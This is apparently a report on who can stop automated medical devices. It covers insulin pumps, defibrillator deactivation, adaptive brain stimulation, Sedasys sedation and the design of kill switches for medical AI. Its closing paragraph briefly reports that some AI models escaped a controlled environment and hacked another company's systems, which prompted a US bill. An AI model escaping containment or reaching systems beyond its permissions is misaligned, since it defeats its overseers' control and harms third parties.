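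Type 1 diabetes is a harder test because nothing in the body makes up for a late dose. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary results from CLOSE-IT, the longest trial of such systems to date. After 12 weeks of announcing meals, adults with type 1 diabetes either continued or stopped for another 12 weeks. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time with their glucose in range, against 69% for those who continued. After adjustment the difference was 2.2 points, about half an hour a day, and the results ruled out a loss of much more than 6 points. That seems a small loss in exchange for not counting carbohydrates at every meal, although the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

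No company had clearance to sell a system for use this way when Lal and colleagues wrote in January 2026. In November, MiniMed (2026) still described its fully closed-loop technology as investigational. Its newly cleared pump can add some insulin when the wearer misses or underestimates a meal dose.

### Patients who built their own

The software used in CLOSE-IT came from patients rather than a company. Years before anyone could buy an automated system, people with diabetes and their families wrote programs that linked existing pumps and sensors, and published the code for others to use, in a movement they called #WeAreNotWaiting. *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life Among Loop Users* describes them as "hacking" licensed devices, because regulators had approved the pump and sensor but not the program connecting them.

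These users took control that manufacturers hadn't offered. According to Lal and colleagues, OpenAPS, one of the main programs, has more adjustable settings than any other automated system, and anyone can inspect how it calculates a dose. A user can count carbohydrates precisely at breakfast, enter a rough estimate at lunch and enter nothing at dinner. Users can also decide how aggressively the program responds to rising glucose, which companies usually decide for all their users.

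The safety evidence is encouraging but limited. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) followed 558 people who started using a program called Loop. Over six months, the share of time their glucose stayed in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. The participants had chosen Loop themselves, their average glucose was already fairly good, and there was no control group, so the results may not apply to everyone with diabetes.

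Randomised trials address some of these problems. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a trial of AndroidAPS, which runs the OpenAPS algorithm on a phone. The trial found no safety concerns and results similar to those of commercial systems, but it had only 20 participants and each treatment period lasted four weeks. Lal and colleagues also cite a larger randomised trial that supports the algorithm's safety. One of them works on OpenAPS, so they aren't neutral, but they acknowledge reports of acute complications with both home-built and commercial systems, as well as concerns that automated systems in general may carry a higher risk of ketoacidosis than a pump and sensor without automation.

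People who build their own system have no company helpline, so they depend on online volunteers, and many clinicians don't know how to adjust the settings. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Open source automated insulin delivery*, warned that nobody had defined the legal and governance rules for these systems. The FDA has since cleared a version of one of them, Loop, and the twiist pump now uses Loop to adjust insulin. Its wearers can choose a target range anywhere between 87 and 180 mg/dL, and their background rates affect the automatic doses, so people who want that much control no longer have to build the system themselves.

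### What do wearers give up for a simpler pump?

A pump with fewer settings also gives people fewer chances to get them wrong. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them. A pump that needs only a rough meal size tolerates such mistakes better. People can exercise autonomy by delegating these decisions, and the iLet's pivotal trial shows that many can do so and still improve their glucose levels. But the trial compared the iLet with participants' usual care, so it doesn't show that removing the settings caused the improvement.

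The limits on overriding the pump mainly affect wearers who have information the software lacks. A person who feels a cold coming on may expect to need more insulin, but on the iLet they can only lower the target or wait for the readings to rise. Some wearers announce a meal they aren't eating to make the pump give a dose. Beta Bionics warns that this can cause severe low blood sugar and disrupt later meal doses, because the software adapts to the false information. The effects of an override can therefore last longer on a pump that learns than on one with fixed settings. Beta Bionics' *iLet Follow-Up Visit Guide* also tells clinicians that patients shouldn't pause insulin to treat lows.

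The software can work against something the wearer is doing on purpose. Training slides from Texas Children's Hospital describe an early iLet that had no pause feature. They advised people who wanted a snack before exercise to disconnect the pump before eating. Otherwise the iLet could deliver insulin in response to the rise in glucose that the wearer wanted.

The iLet's maker, Beta Bionics (2026), has asked the FDA to clear new software with three versions of the algorithm, which it hopes to sell in the United States by the end of 2026. Having a choice of versions might suit people whose needs differ from the average. But the lack of a manual mode matters more than being unable to fine-tune a dose. A wearer can go for months without missing the carbohydrate ratios, but if the sensor fails on a long trip and they have no replacement, the iLet will eventually stop giving insulin. Most other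 pumps can continue at their manual rates.

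## Who may switch off a defibrillator or a brain stimulator?

Someone who wants to stop an insulin pump can peel it off. A person with an implanted defibrillator has to ask a clinician, because permanently turning off its shocks takes a special programming computer. American patients have a clear right to have the shocks turned off, but many die before anyone discusses it with them. People with brain stimulators can usually stop the treatment with a handheld control. But stimulation occasionally changes what they want, so they may choose differently with the device on than with it off.

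### How a defibrillator works

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) usually sits under the skin near the collarbone, with a wire running to the heart. If the heart rate stays above a limit the clinician has programmed for long enough, the device classifies the rhythm as dangerous. Many models also check the pattern of the beats, since exercise makes a healthy heart race too. The ICD may first try to interrupt the rhythm with a burst of rapid pulses, called antitachycardia pacing. If that fails, it delivers a shock. This can all happen within seconds, too fast for anyone to ask the patient's permission.

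About half of people with ICDs get potentially painful shocks at some point, according to *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning*. Most would accept that to survive a cardiac arrest. But the device applies the same rules to someone who is dying of cancer and no longer wants to be rescued. *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (Lampert, Hayes and colleagues) opens with an account of a man whose defibrillator shocked him 12 times in one night. Staff adjusted it and sent him home, but the shocks resumed the next day.

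### Why can't patients turn off the shocks at home?

A clinician turns off the shocks by reprogramming the ICD through the skin with the manufacturer's equipment. Lampert and colleagues say the responsible physician must order this and specify which functions to turn off. The physician must also record that the patient has the capacity to decide and has discussed the consequences. The patient doesn't have to sign a consent form, although earlier guidelines required one.

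If the patient is too ill to travel, somebody has to bring the equipment to them, often an employee of the manufacturer. In one survey, company representatives carried out about half of all deactivations, although Lampert and colleagues say medical staff should do it themselves, with technical help from the representative. A representative whose personal beliefs conflict with deactivation can refuse to take part but must find a replacement. If company policy forbids representatives from taking part, the physician has to find another way to have the device deactivated.

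A magnet is the closest thing patients have to an off switch. Holding one over an ICD suspends the shocks in most models, usually without affecting the device's ability to pace a slow heart. The effect is temporary and varies with the manufacturer and settings. Lampert and colleagues suggest that clinicians consider giving terminally ill patients a ring-shaped magnet with instructions.

Giving everyone a magnet would be risky because a healthy 50-year-old who suspended the device after one frightening shock could die of the next dangerous rhythm. That risk is a good reason to have a conversation before anyone turns off the shocks, but not to make a dying person wait for a technician.

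### The right to deactivation

The Heart Rhythm Society (2010), a professional body for heart rhythm specialists, published the statement by Lampert and colleagues with the support of European and American medical societies. It reaffirmed the statement in March 2023 and plans to assess it again in 2028. The statement's central principle is that a patient with capacity may refuse any treatment or have it withdrawn, even if they aren't terminally ill and will die without it. If the patient lacks capacity, their legal representative has the same right.

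The legal argument relies on cases about other treatments. In *Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a right to refuse a ventilator. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court confirmed that patients can refuse life-sustaining treatment, including a feeding tube. Lampert and colleagues argue that these rights cover ICDs and pacemakers too, although the US Supreme Court had not yet ruled on those devices specifically, because a patient's right to refuse doesn't depend on the type of treatment. A clinician who continues a treatment after the patient has refused it commits battery, whatever the clinician's motives.

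Clinicians can decline to turn off a device if doing so conflicts with their beliefs, but they must involve a willing colleague. Patients may ask a surgeon to take the device out, but the surgeon can refuse, because reprogramming it has the same effect without the risks of an operation.

Patients can also choose something between full treatment and none. They can have the shocks turned off and keep the pacing, or decline a replacement when the battery runs down. A "do not resuscitate" order doesn't turn off an ICD. Some patients may want such an order and still want the ICD to treat a sudden dangerous rhythm, so clinicians need to ask about each separately.

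### Are pacemakers different?

A pacemaker sends small, usually painless pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Some people have no heartbeat without it and would die immediately if someone turned it off. Clinicians who readily turn off an ICD's shocks can therefore hesitate to turn off a pacemaker. In a survey that Lampert and colleagues cite, about 10% of clinicians who care for people with these devices regarded turning off a pacemaker in a patient who depends on it as assisted suicide or euthanasia.

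Lampert and colleagues reply that the clinician intends to remove an unwanted treatment, and that the patient dies of the underlying heart disease. Doctors widely accept turning off ventilators, which work continuously, as pacemakers do. People also stop dialysis after years of treatment, so having had a pacemaker for years doesn't rule out turning it off. Lampert and colleagues don't think it matters that the pacemaker is inside the body.

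A subtler objection is that a pacemaker is like a transplanted kidney, which becomes part of the patient. Removing the kidney to end the patient's life would look like killing. Lampert and colleagues answer that a transplant responds to the body's needs and works without outside power or expert control, while a pacemaker is more like dialysis. This distinction is not very sharp, since many pacemakers speed up when the wearer climbs stairs and can run for years on one battery. Their comparison with a pig's heart valve is more convincing, because removing an implanted valve means opening the chest and causing a new injury, whereas turning off a pacemaker leaves the patient with the disease they already had.

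Anyone who accepts turning off a ventilator at a patient's request therefore has little reason to treat a pacemaker differently in principle. But the practical case for turning off a pacemaker is often weaker. Pacing doesn't hurt, and in a patient who still has some heartbeat, stopping it may cause breathlessness or fainting without bringing death much closer. The law also varies. Lampert and colleagues noted in 2010 that some European countries prohibited turning off pacing in patients who depend on it. The European *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* concentrates on defibrillators.

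### How often do clinicians turn off the shocks?

Estimates of how many people with defibrillators get shocks near death vary with the patients and the period studied. Lampert and colleagues report that 20% get shocks in the last weeks of life. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 9% had shocks in their last month. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* reports that up to 33% of people who don't die suddenly are shocked in their last 24 hours.

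Guidelines recommend discussing deactivation before the surgeon implants the device and again as the patient's health changes. Most patients don't appear to get that conversation, which had taken place for 27% of patients in a 2004 study and 35% in a 2018 study. Relatives often have to raise the subject, and they make more than half of deactivation requests, according to *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’*.

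The most detailed recent figures come from Leiden in the Netherlands. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 1,606 people with ICDs who died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had turned off the shocks for 42% of them. The rate rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, with most of the increase before 2015. A third of the deactivations happened on the last day of life.

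The 42% figure makes practice look somewhat worse than it was, because it includes people who died suddenly, before anyone could act. Without them and those whose cause of death was unknown, the rate is about 50%. The study also doesn't show how many patients considered deactivation and decided against it.

Even so, the differences between illnesses suggest missed opportunities. Clinicians turned off the shocks for 59% of those who died of cancer but only 45% of those who died of heart failure, which has a less predictable course. In a smaller study, *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020), clinicians turned them off for 12 of 51 patients. Al Jaff and colleagues suggest starting the conversation after a hospital admission, since about one in six people admitted with heart failure die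 within 30 days. A battery change would be another good occasion, since 11% of the Leiden patients had a device replaced in the last year of their lives.

### How adaptive brain stimulation works

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease, which causes stiffness, slowness and tremor. A stimulator in the chest sends a current through electrodes in the brain. Conventional stimulation stays at a steady level until somebody changes the settings. Adaptive stimulation adjusts its strength automatically in response to signals from the patient's brain.

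The same electrodes record the signal. In Parkinson's disease, groups of cells deep in the brain tend to fire together in a rhythm called beta activity, which is often stronger when movement is slow and stiff. In an early system, described in *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014), a computer filtered the recording around each patient's beta rhythm and measured the rhythm's strength. When the signal crossed a threshold, the stimulator ramped up over 250 milliseconds to a voltage the researchers had chosen beforehand.

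Medtronic's BrainSense system can adjust stimulation using one or two thresholds for a brain signal. With one, stimulation rises when the signal is above the threshold and falls when it is below. With two, stimulation rises when the signal is above the upper threshold, falls when it is below the lower one and does not change in between. A dose of medication that weakens the signal can therefore reduce stimulation until the drug wears off. The clinician sets the thresholds and the range within which the current may vary.

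The method needs a brain signal strong enough to follow. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* reports that clinicians found such a signal in about 85% of trial patients on medication and 92% of those off it.

### The ADAPT-PD trial and American approval

The FDA approved BrainSense on February 24, 2025, based on the ADAPT-PD trial. All 68 participants already had a brain stimulator. The published report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), is subtitled "A Nonrandomized Clinical Trial" and describes the trial as open-label, meaning patients knew what treatment they were getting. Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson’s disease* (2025), which drew on Medtronic's press release, instead called the trial randomised and single-blind.

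The trial met its main goal, as most participants on adaptive stimulation had enough hours of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements, judged against their earlier continuous treatment. Medtronic reports 17 side effects of stimulation, none serious, among 45 people while clinicians were testing the adaptive settings. EMJ's *Personalised Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* reports that nearly all such effects resolved during set-up and that no serious device-related complications occurred in ten months of follow-up.

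Participants also preferred adaptive stimulation, according to Parkinson's News Today's *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology*. Enthusiasm for something new may have influenced them, as in the smaller study of eight patients. The participants had been stable on continuous stimulation, so the trial is better evidence for switching such patients to the adaptive mode than for starting new patients on it.

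More than 40,000 people worldwide already had a compatible stimulator when the approval came. Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* explains that clinicians could turn on the new software wirelessly. No surgery is necessary, but patients should give new consent because they originally agreed to stimulation that a person adjusted.

### What can patients change themselves?

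Patients can usually turn the stimulator on or off with a handheld controller. If the clinician allows it, they may also be able to adjust the strength within set limits or switch between programs, including from adaptive to continuous stimulation. They can't change the thresholds or choose a different brain signal. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, point out that patients can reduce or stop a drug at once, whatever their doctor advises, but depend largely on the doctor to adjust a stimulator's settings.

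Medtronic presents the reduced need for manual adjustment as a benefit, and it probably is for someone whose hands shake. But a patient who dislikes how the adaptive mode feels needs a way to turn off the automation without also turning off the treatment, such as a program that restores their old continuous settings.

Turning off stimulation altogether can be very unpleasant. Tremor may return within minutes, and other symptoms over the next few hours. Some patients become unable to walk, and those with advanced disease occasionally develop a life-threatening state of severe rigidity and fever, particularly if the battery fails after years of treatment. Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, notes reports of rebound depression in people treated for depression when their stimulator went off. A patient who is free to switch off the device may therefore be unable to tolerate doing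 so.

### The man who had to choose between mania and immobility

A Dutch case shows how brain stimulation can affect a patient's ability to make decisions about the treatment. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had had continuous stimulation for Parkinson's disease for three years. It helped him move but made him manic. He became grandiose and chaotic, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions, and a mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned but he could no longer get out of bed, and they couldn't find an intermediate setting that worked.

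He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. His doctors asked him while the stimulation was not affecting his judgement. He chose the ward, and they committed him there.

Such an extreme case is probably rare. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (de Almeida Lellis, Menacho Herbas and da Silva, 2024) reviewed 11 studies. Two reported mania on its own, and five found depression to be the most frequent psychiatric disorder. An adaptive stimulator wouldn't necessarily have helped him, because one that follows a movement-related signal could keep raising the current without detecting that the patient was becoming manic.

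### Do the wishes that count come with the device on or off?

The law gives a fairly clear answer in the Dutch case. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, use the Mental Capacity Act of England and Wales as their example. To have capacity, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The man could do this only with the stimulation reduced, so the choice he made then is the one that counts.

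Some patients may be better able to decide with the device on. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, whose stimulator controls her epilepsy. Without it, seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so her doctors should ask her while it is on. The Act requires all practicable steps to help someone decide. Meier and D'Sa conclude that if a patient with a stimulator lacks capacity, clinicians should try switching the device on if it is off, or off if it is on, at least once.

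Glannon thinks the Dutch patient could choose freely despite his desperation, because neither desperation nor mild depression removes the capacity to decide, and he sees no obvious sign that the man's emotions had impaired it. He also thinks the man benefited from the choice, because he would still remember being unable to move and feel the relief of moving again. This is his reply to the objection that mania might have made the man a different person, who couldn't benefit from the first person's choice.

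Others have discussed whether the patient chose stimulation because he felt more authentic with it. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation, since no testimony from the patient supports it. The speculation is also unnecessary here, because a competent person can reasonably prefer being able to move, whether or not mania feels like their true self.

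The question is much harder if the patient has capacity with the stimulator on and with it off, but wants different things in each state. Meier and D'Sa's example is Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simpler operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a bigger operation that might remove the cancer. She understands the options equally well in both states.

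Meier and D'Sa set out five ways to proceed. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming her stimulator is normally on and she had that consultation first.

| Which preference to follow | Result for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The one from her usual device state | Simpler operation | Her settings may change after surgery |
| The latest | Bigger operation | It may reflect a state she is rarely in |
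| The earliest | Simpler operation | She had the least time to think |
| Whatever she decides after reviewing her reasons from both states | Unknown | She is always in one state or the other when she reviews them |
| A new plan that she accepts in both states | Unknown | No such plan may exist |

They don't recommend one method for everyone, because that would require settling what makes a preference authentic. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (2017), for example, proposes judging authenticity by a person's values over time. On that approach, it would help to know how Ruth had dealt with serious illness before.

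English law currently follows the latest decision a patient makes with capacity. If Ruth's surgeons had held the two consultations in the opposite order, the law would have favoured the opposite operation. That is a good reason to show her what she said in each state and let her respond, at least when the decision is this serious and can wait a few hours. If she refuses to change the settings, however, she still has the right to choose her treatment. Switching off is also a poor test for people whose stimulator treats a psychiatric illness, because it could cause extreme distress or put them in danger.

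Adaptive stimulation would complicate the comparison because the current keeps changing, so there is no single "on" state. Clinicians might have to hold the current at a typical level while they talk to the patient.

### Can an advance directive settle the matter?

An advance directive records what a person wants to happen, or who should decide for them, if they lose capacity. It suits defibrillators well because the device doesn't alter the patient's wishes about shocks. Lampert and colleagues cite research in which people with ICDs who had planned their care were less likely to have shocks while dying. They also report that many people with implanted heart devices have directives, but very few of those directives mention the device. A patient could add a sentence saying when to turn off the shocks.

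The Dutch man's choice resembled an advance directive, since he was deciding about a time when he would be incompetent. Glannon points out that, unlike someone with dementia, he would lose capacity as soon as the stimulation resumed and could regain it if somebody reduced the stimulation. His doctors therefore didn't need to treat his first answer as final. Glannon argues that they should offer to pause the stimulation later and ask him again.

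A useful directive for this man would say how often to do that, and what to do if he resisted while manic. Each review would leave him unable to move for a time, and Glannon would respect a competent decision to refuse reviews altogether. That seems right as long as his situation stays the same. But if a new treatment that might control the mania became available, he would have refused without knowing about an option that could change his mind.

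A directive can't make someone like Ruth choose as she would have done before the implant, because a patient with capacity can overrule anything they wrote earlier. Richter reaches a similar conclusion about personality change. A patient might write before surgery that doctors should remove the implant if it makes them unrecognisable, then afterwards be competent, unpleasant and happy to keep it. Removing it against their wishes would seriously violate their autonomy. The earlier document could still give the family and doctors a reason to ask whether the patient has noticed the change.

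### When the company or the trial ends

Sometimes the patient and the doctor both want to continue, but the treatment stops because nobody will support the device. Implants need new batteries, spare parts and software for adjusting them, and often only the original manufacturer can supply these.

NeuroVista, which made the seizure-warning implant in the Australian trial, ran out of money, and participants had the devices removed, including one woman who badly wanted to keep hers. Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, closed in 2019 and left hundreds of people without technical support. Second Sight stopped supporting its implant for blind people after running into financial trouble, so users whose equipment broke could lose the limited vision it gave them.

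The right to refuse treatment allows patients to have a device turned off, but it doesn't help those who want to keep using one, because it doesn't oblige a company to keep making batteries. Removing the implant carries the risks of surgery, and leaving it in place may complicate later scans or operations. A patient who has arranged their life around the device also loses more than someone who never had it.

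Leentjens and colleagues argue that justice requires continuity of treatment for people with brain stimulators, who often depend on very few centres. This is best arranged before surgery, when the patient can still decline. The company or research sponsor could set aside money for replacements, follow-up care and removal, and deposit its software and technical documents with someone who could take over if it closed. The consent form should say how long that support will last and who will pay afterwards. If nobody has agreed to pay, the patient needs to know that the treatment may stop even if it is working.

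## What would a kill switch for medical AI have to do?

A kill switch for medical AI would have to stop the software's decisions without stopping care the patient can't do without, such as mechanical ventilation. The design also depends on who uses the switch, since patients, clinicians and manufacturers need to stop different things at different speeds.

### Who stops what, and how quickly?

A patient's stop control ends or pauses treatment for that patient alone. If the treatment hurts or frightens them, the control should work within seconds and without anyone else's permission. It should not turn off monitoring, alarms or any treatment they still want. For example, an Omnipod 5 wearer who switches back to manual mode stops the automatic dosing but still gets background insulin.

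A sedated patient can't press an off switch, but engineers can make sedation safer by requiring the patient to be awake enough to ask for more. In *Patient-maintained versus anaesthetist-controlled propofol sedation during elective primary lower-limb arthroplasty*, a randomised trial, people having joint replacements under spinal anaesthesia pressed a button when they wanted more of the sedative propofol. They used 39% less of it than patients whose anaesthetist controlled the dose. Six patients in the anaesthetists' group reached the two deepest levels on the sedation scale, and nobody in the button group did. The anaesthetists may have wanted deeper sedation, so these weren't necessarily errors.

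A clinician's override leaves the system running, and it has to come before the system's decision takes effect or soon enough afterwards to undo it. In a closed-loop system, changing a single dose may achieve little, because the software can reverse the change after the next measurement. To make the change last, the clinician needs to be able to alter the target or leave automatic mode.

Some actions, such as a defibrillator's shock, happen too fast for anyone to override. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter from a society of regulatory specialists, describes a device as having no human control if nobody can intervene in time. Its example is an eye surgery robot, which might be safer without real-time human control because people can't sense or decide well enough at that speed. Periodic reviews of the robot's results then become an important part of supervising it.

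The manufacturer or a regulator should control the switch that stops an AI for all patients, which is meant for faults that no single patient or clinician could recognise, such as an update that makes every pump give slightly too much insulin. If a company discovered that fault at 3 a.m. and remotely disabled 100,000 pumps, most wearers would be asleep and could wake up with little insulin left in their bodies. It would be safer to restore the previous software or switch the pumps to manual rates, and to alert wearers to the change. The maker of a diagnostic program can block new results immediately, but clinics would also need a list of the patients the faulty version had cleared.

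### What do engineers have to build?

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices comes closest to specifying these controls. It isn't binding, it makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, and implants may need safeguards that it doesn't cover. It relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers. The latest published version, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), combines the 2007 text with two amendments. A second edition that will replace it is under development, according to ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*. Work on that edition dates from January 2026, according to ISS's *Medical electrical equipment*, a listing from Serbia's standards institute.

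A device needs a safe state for each way it can fail. For example, the FDA's guidance suggests that if a sensor comes loose, a drug pump could continue at a preset rate while it alerts staff. That suits a drug that is unsafe to stop suddenly, but it would be dangerous if the patient had already received too much. When the Omnipod 5 loses its sensor, it reduces this risk by using the lower of two rates.

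Fixed limits make it less likely that anyone will need the switch. The FDA suggests limiting the dose, the speed at which it can change and the total over time, counting any drug the body hasn't responded to yet. A machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the level in air.

Whether to stop a treatment suddenly or gradually depends on what happens as it wears off. Staff can usually stop propofol at once because its effects are brief. If a drug is maintaining a patient's blood pressure, stopping it suddenly could make the pressure collapse, so staff normally reduce the dose in steps.

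A closed loop can also hide the signs that would normally set off an alarm. If a patient is bleeding internally, a pump may keep their blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The blood pressure alarm then doesn't go off until the pump reaches its maximum rate and can no longer compensate. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show how much treatment they are delivering and warn users when the device is approaching its limits.

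After an alarm, somebody has to take over. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how long users take to react, what training they need and whether they have access to the controls. The safe state has to protect the patient until the handover is complete, so two minutes of protection isn't enough if a nurse needs four to notice the alarm, reach the bed and work out what is wrong. The display should show why automation stopped, how much drug the patient has received and how their vital signs have changed. If a manufacturer relies on users to recognise danger and intervene, the FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard.

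Restarting has risks too. A doctor may give a dose by hand while the automation is off, and software that has no record of it could add another full dose. The FDA recommends that the device prompt for any treatment the patient received in the meantime before automatic mode resumes. It also recommends a log of mode changes, adjustments and human interventions, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure. The instructions should state who has access to the log, but the guidance doesn't require that patients have access. Patients should have it, because they need to know why a device stopped when deciding whether to go back to it.

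### How Sedasys stopped itself

Sedasys, a sedation machine from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon, had many of these features. The FDA approved it in May 2013 for colonoscopies and upper-gut examinations in adults without serious illness. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician chose the rate of propofol and the machine calculated the starting dose. Sedasys then monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and tested whether the patient could squeeze a handset in response to a sound or vibration.

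Sedasys responded to trouble in stages. A yellow alarm, set off for example when blood oxygen fell to 92%, paused the propofol, which resumed at a lower rate when the patient recovered. A red alarm for dangerously low oxygen or stopped breathing ended the infusion until a clinician restarted it by hand. The machine also raised the oxygen supply from its usual 2 litres a minute to 8 when blood oxygen fell below 96%, and to 12 when it reached 88%. Oxygen and monitoring therefore continued when the sedative stopped.

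Low blood pressure also set off a red alarm but did not stop the drug. The cause might be a reflex rather than too much propofol, so the clinician had to decide. Clinicians also had the final say on extra doses of the sedative. They could give one during any alarm, even to a patient who had low oxygen or had stopped breathing, although the machine warned them against it in those cases.

Stopping propofol doesn't open a blocked airway, and *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* points out that Sedasys couldn't manage airway and breathing complications, which need immediate treatment. In the main trial, a measure combining the depth and length of drops in blood oxygen was about a quarter as high with Sedasys as with the usual sedatives, but Sedasys caused more episodes of deeper sedation than intended. The FDA required a specially trained team member to give the sedation and an anaesthesia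 professional to be on site to help in an emergency.

The FDA was willing to consider removing the requirement for an anaesthesia professional if two further studies went well. One would record whether trained users responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure could keep the requirement in place. The other would count how many of 7,430 patients an anaesthesia professional had to rescue. Two rescues would count as failure, as would one that resulted from poor training. The limit makes statistical sense because one rescue would give 99% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, while two would not. Similar studies of other autonomous devices could test the human safeguard as well as the machine.

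### Why did Ethicon withdraw Sedasys?

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the business, and denied that safety was a reason. Gapinski (2016) points to weak sales, a restructuring at Johnson & Johnson and the way insurers paid for sedation. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. But the professional typically charged a separate fee, while the clinic had to cover the machine's costs from its fixed payment for the procedure, so it could lose money by using Sedasys.

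Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, add that Sedasys was too slow for many short procedures and couldn't provide deep sedation. It could lower the dose by itself but not raise it. That was sensible because a mistaken reduction is usually less dangerous than a mistaken increase, but it left staff with more to do.

The requirement that a professional be nearby was also unclear. Gapinski quotes a former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists who didn't know whether the professional had to be in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the building. Any rule that requires human backup should set a maximum response time, because a patient who has stopped breathing may not survive a wait of a few minutes.

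Ethicon had already recalled Sedasys in May 2015 for a different reason, in a Class 1 recall, the most serious category. According to *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a record published by the investigative journalists at ICIJ, disinfecting methods not listed in the instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic. A bedside stop button can't deal with a fault like this, which a manufacturer is more likely to notice from reports across many hospitals. The 2016 withdrawal, by contrast, ended access to a machine that at least two of the first four hospitals to use it wanted to keep.

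### Should the stop be easy to reach or locked?

A stop that is easy to reach is useful in an emergency, but a child could press it by accident, and an abusive partner could use it to harm the patient. If it works remotely, a hacker might use it too, and the FDA lists cybersecurity threats among the hazards that manufacturers should consider. A locked stop reduces these risks but may leave a nurse looking for a password while the patient gets worse. Coercion is especially hard to prevent, because a relative could pressure the patient into entering the password.

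Whether to lock the stop button depends on whether accidental stops or delayed ones do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlocked button leads to 20 accidental stops in 10,000 treatments, while a locked one delays staff in five real emergencies. With sedation, the unlocked button is better, because most of the 20 accidents would cause some discomfort, but any of the five delays could cause brain damage. With a ventilator, each accidental stop could kill someone if nobody noticed, so the lock looks better.

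A good safe state makes this choice easier. If the ventilator's button turned off only the automatic adjustments and left the machine breathing at preset settings, an accidental press would do much less harm and staff could manage without the lock. Designers can also separate a temporary pause from a permanent stop. For example, a magnet temporarily suspends an implanted defibrillator's shocks, but only a clinician's programming device can turn them off permanently.

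Patients should be able to stop their own device without a password or an internet connection wherever a brief interruption is safe. The control that stops every patient's device needs the strongest protection, because otherwise one stolen password could disable thousands of them. Requiring two people to authorise a system-wide stop would usually delay it by only a few minutes.

The table applies this reasoning to different treatments. Some of the controls already exist, while others are proposals.

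| Therapy or decision | Harm from continuing | Harm from stopping | Control that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol sedation | Breathing may stop | Discomfort during the procedure | Automatic stop, manual restart and someone nearby who can manage the airway |
| Automated insulin | Dangerously low blood sugar | Ketoacidosis within hours | A pause the wearer can reach, a reminder to restart and backup insulin |
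| Ventilation | Lung injury or the wrong amount of oxygen | Death within minutes | A switch to preset breathing, an alarm and equipment for ventilating by hand |
| Blood pressure drugs | Pressure too high or too low | Sudden collapse | A preset rate, an alarm and a clinician who adjusts the dose in steps |
| Defibrillator shocks | Painful or unwanted shocks | Death from the next dangerous rhythm | A temporary pause by magnet and permanent deactivation by a clinician |
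| Adaptive brain stimulation | Changes in mood or movement | Severe symptoms may return | A patient control that restores the old continuous settings |
| Diagnosis from images | More missed disease | Delayed results | A block on new results, human review and a recheck of patients already cleared |
| Prescription renewal | The patient keeps taking an unsuitable drug | The patient runs out of medicine | Referral to a clinician who can decide before the supply ends |

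### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, addresses the loss of control over very powerful AI in general and doesn't give patients or their doctors a way to stop a medical device. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into another company's systems, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

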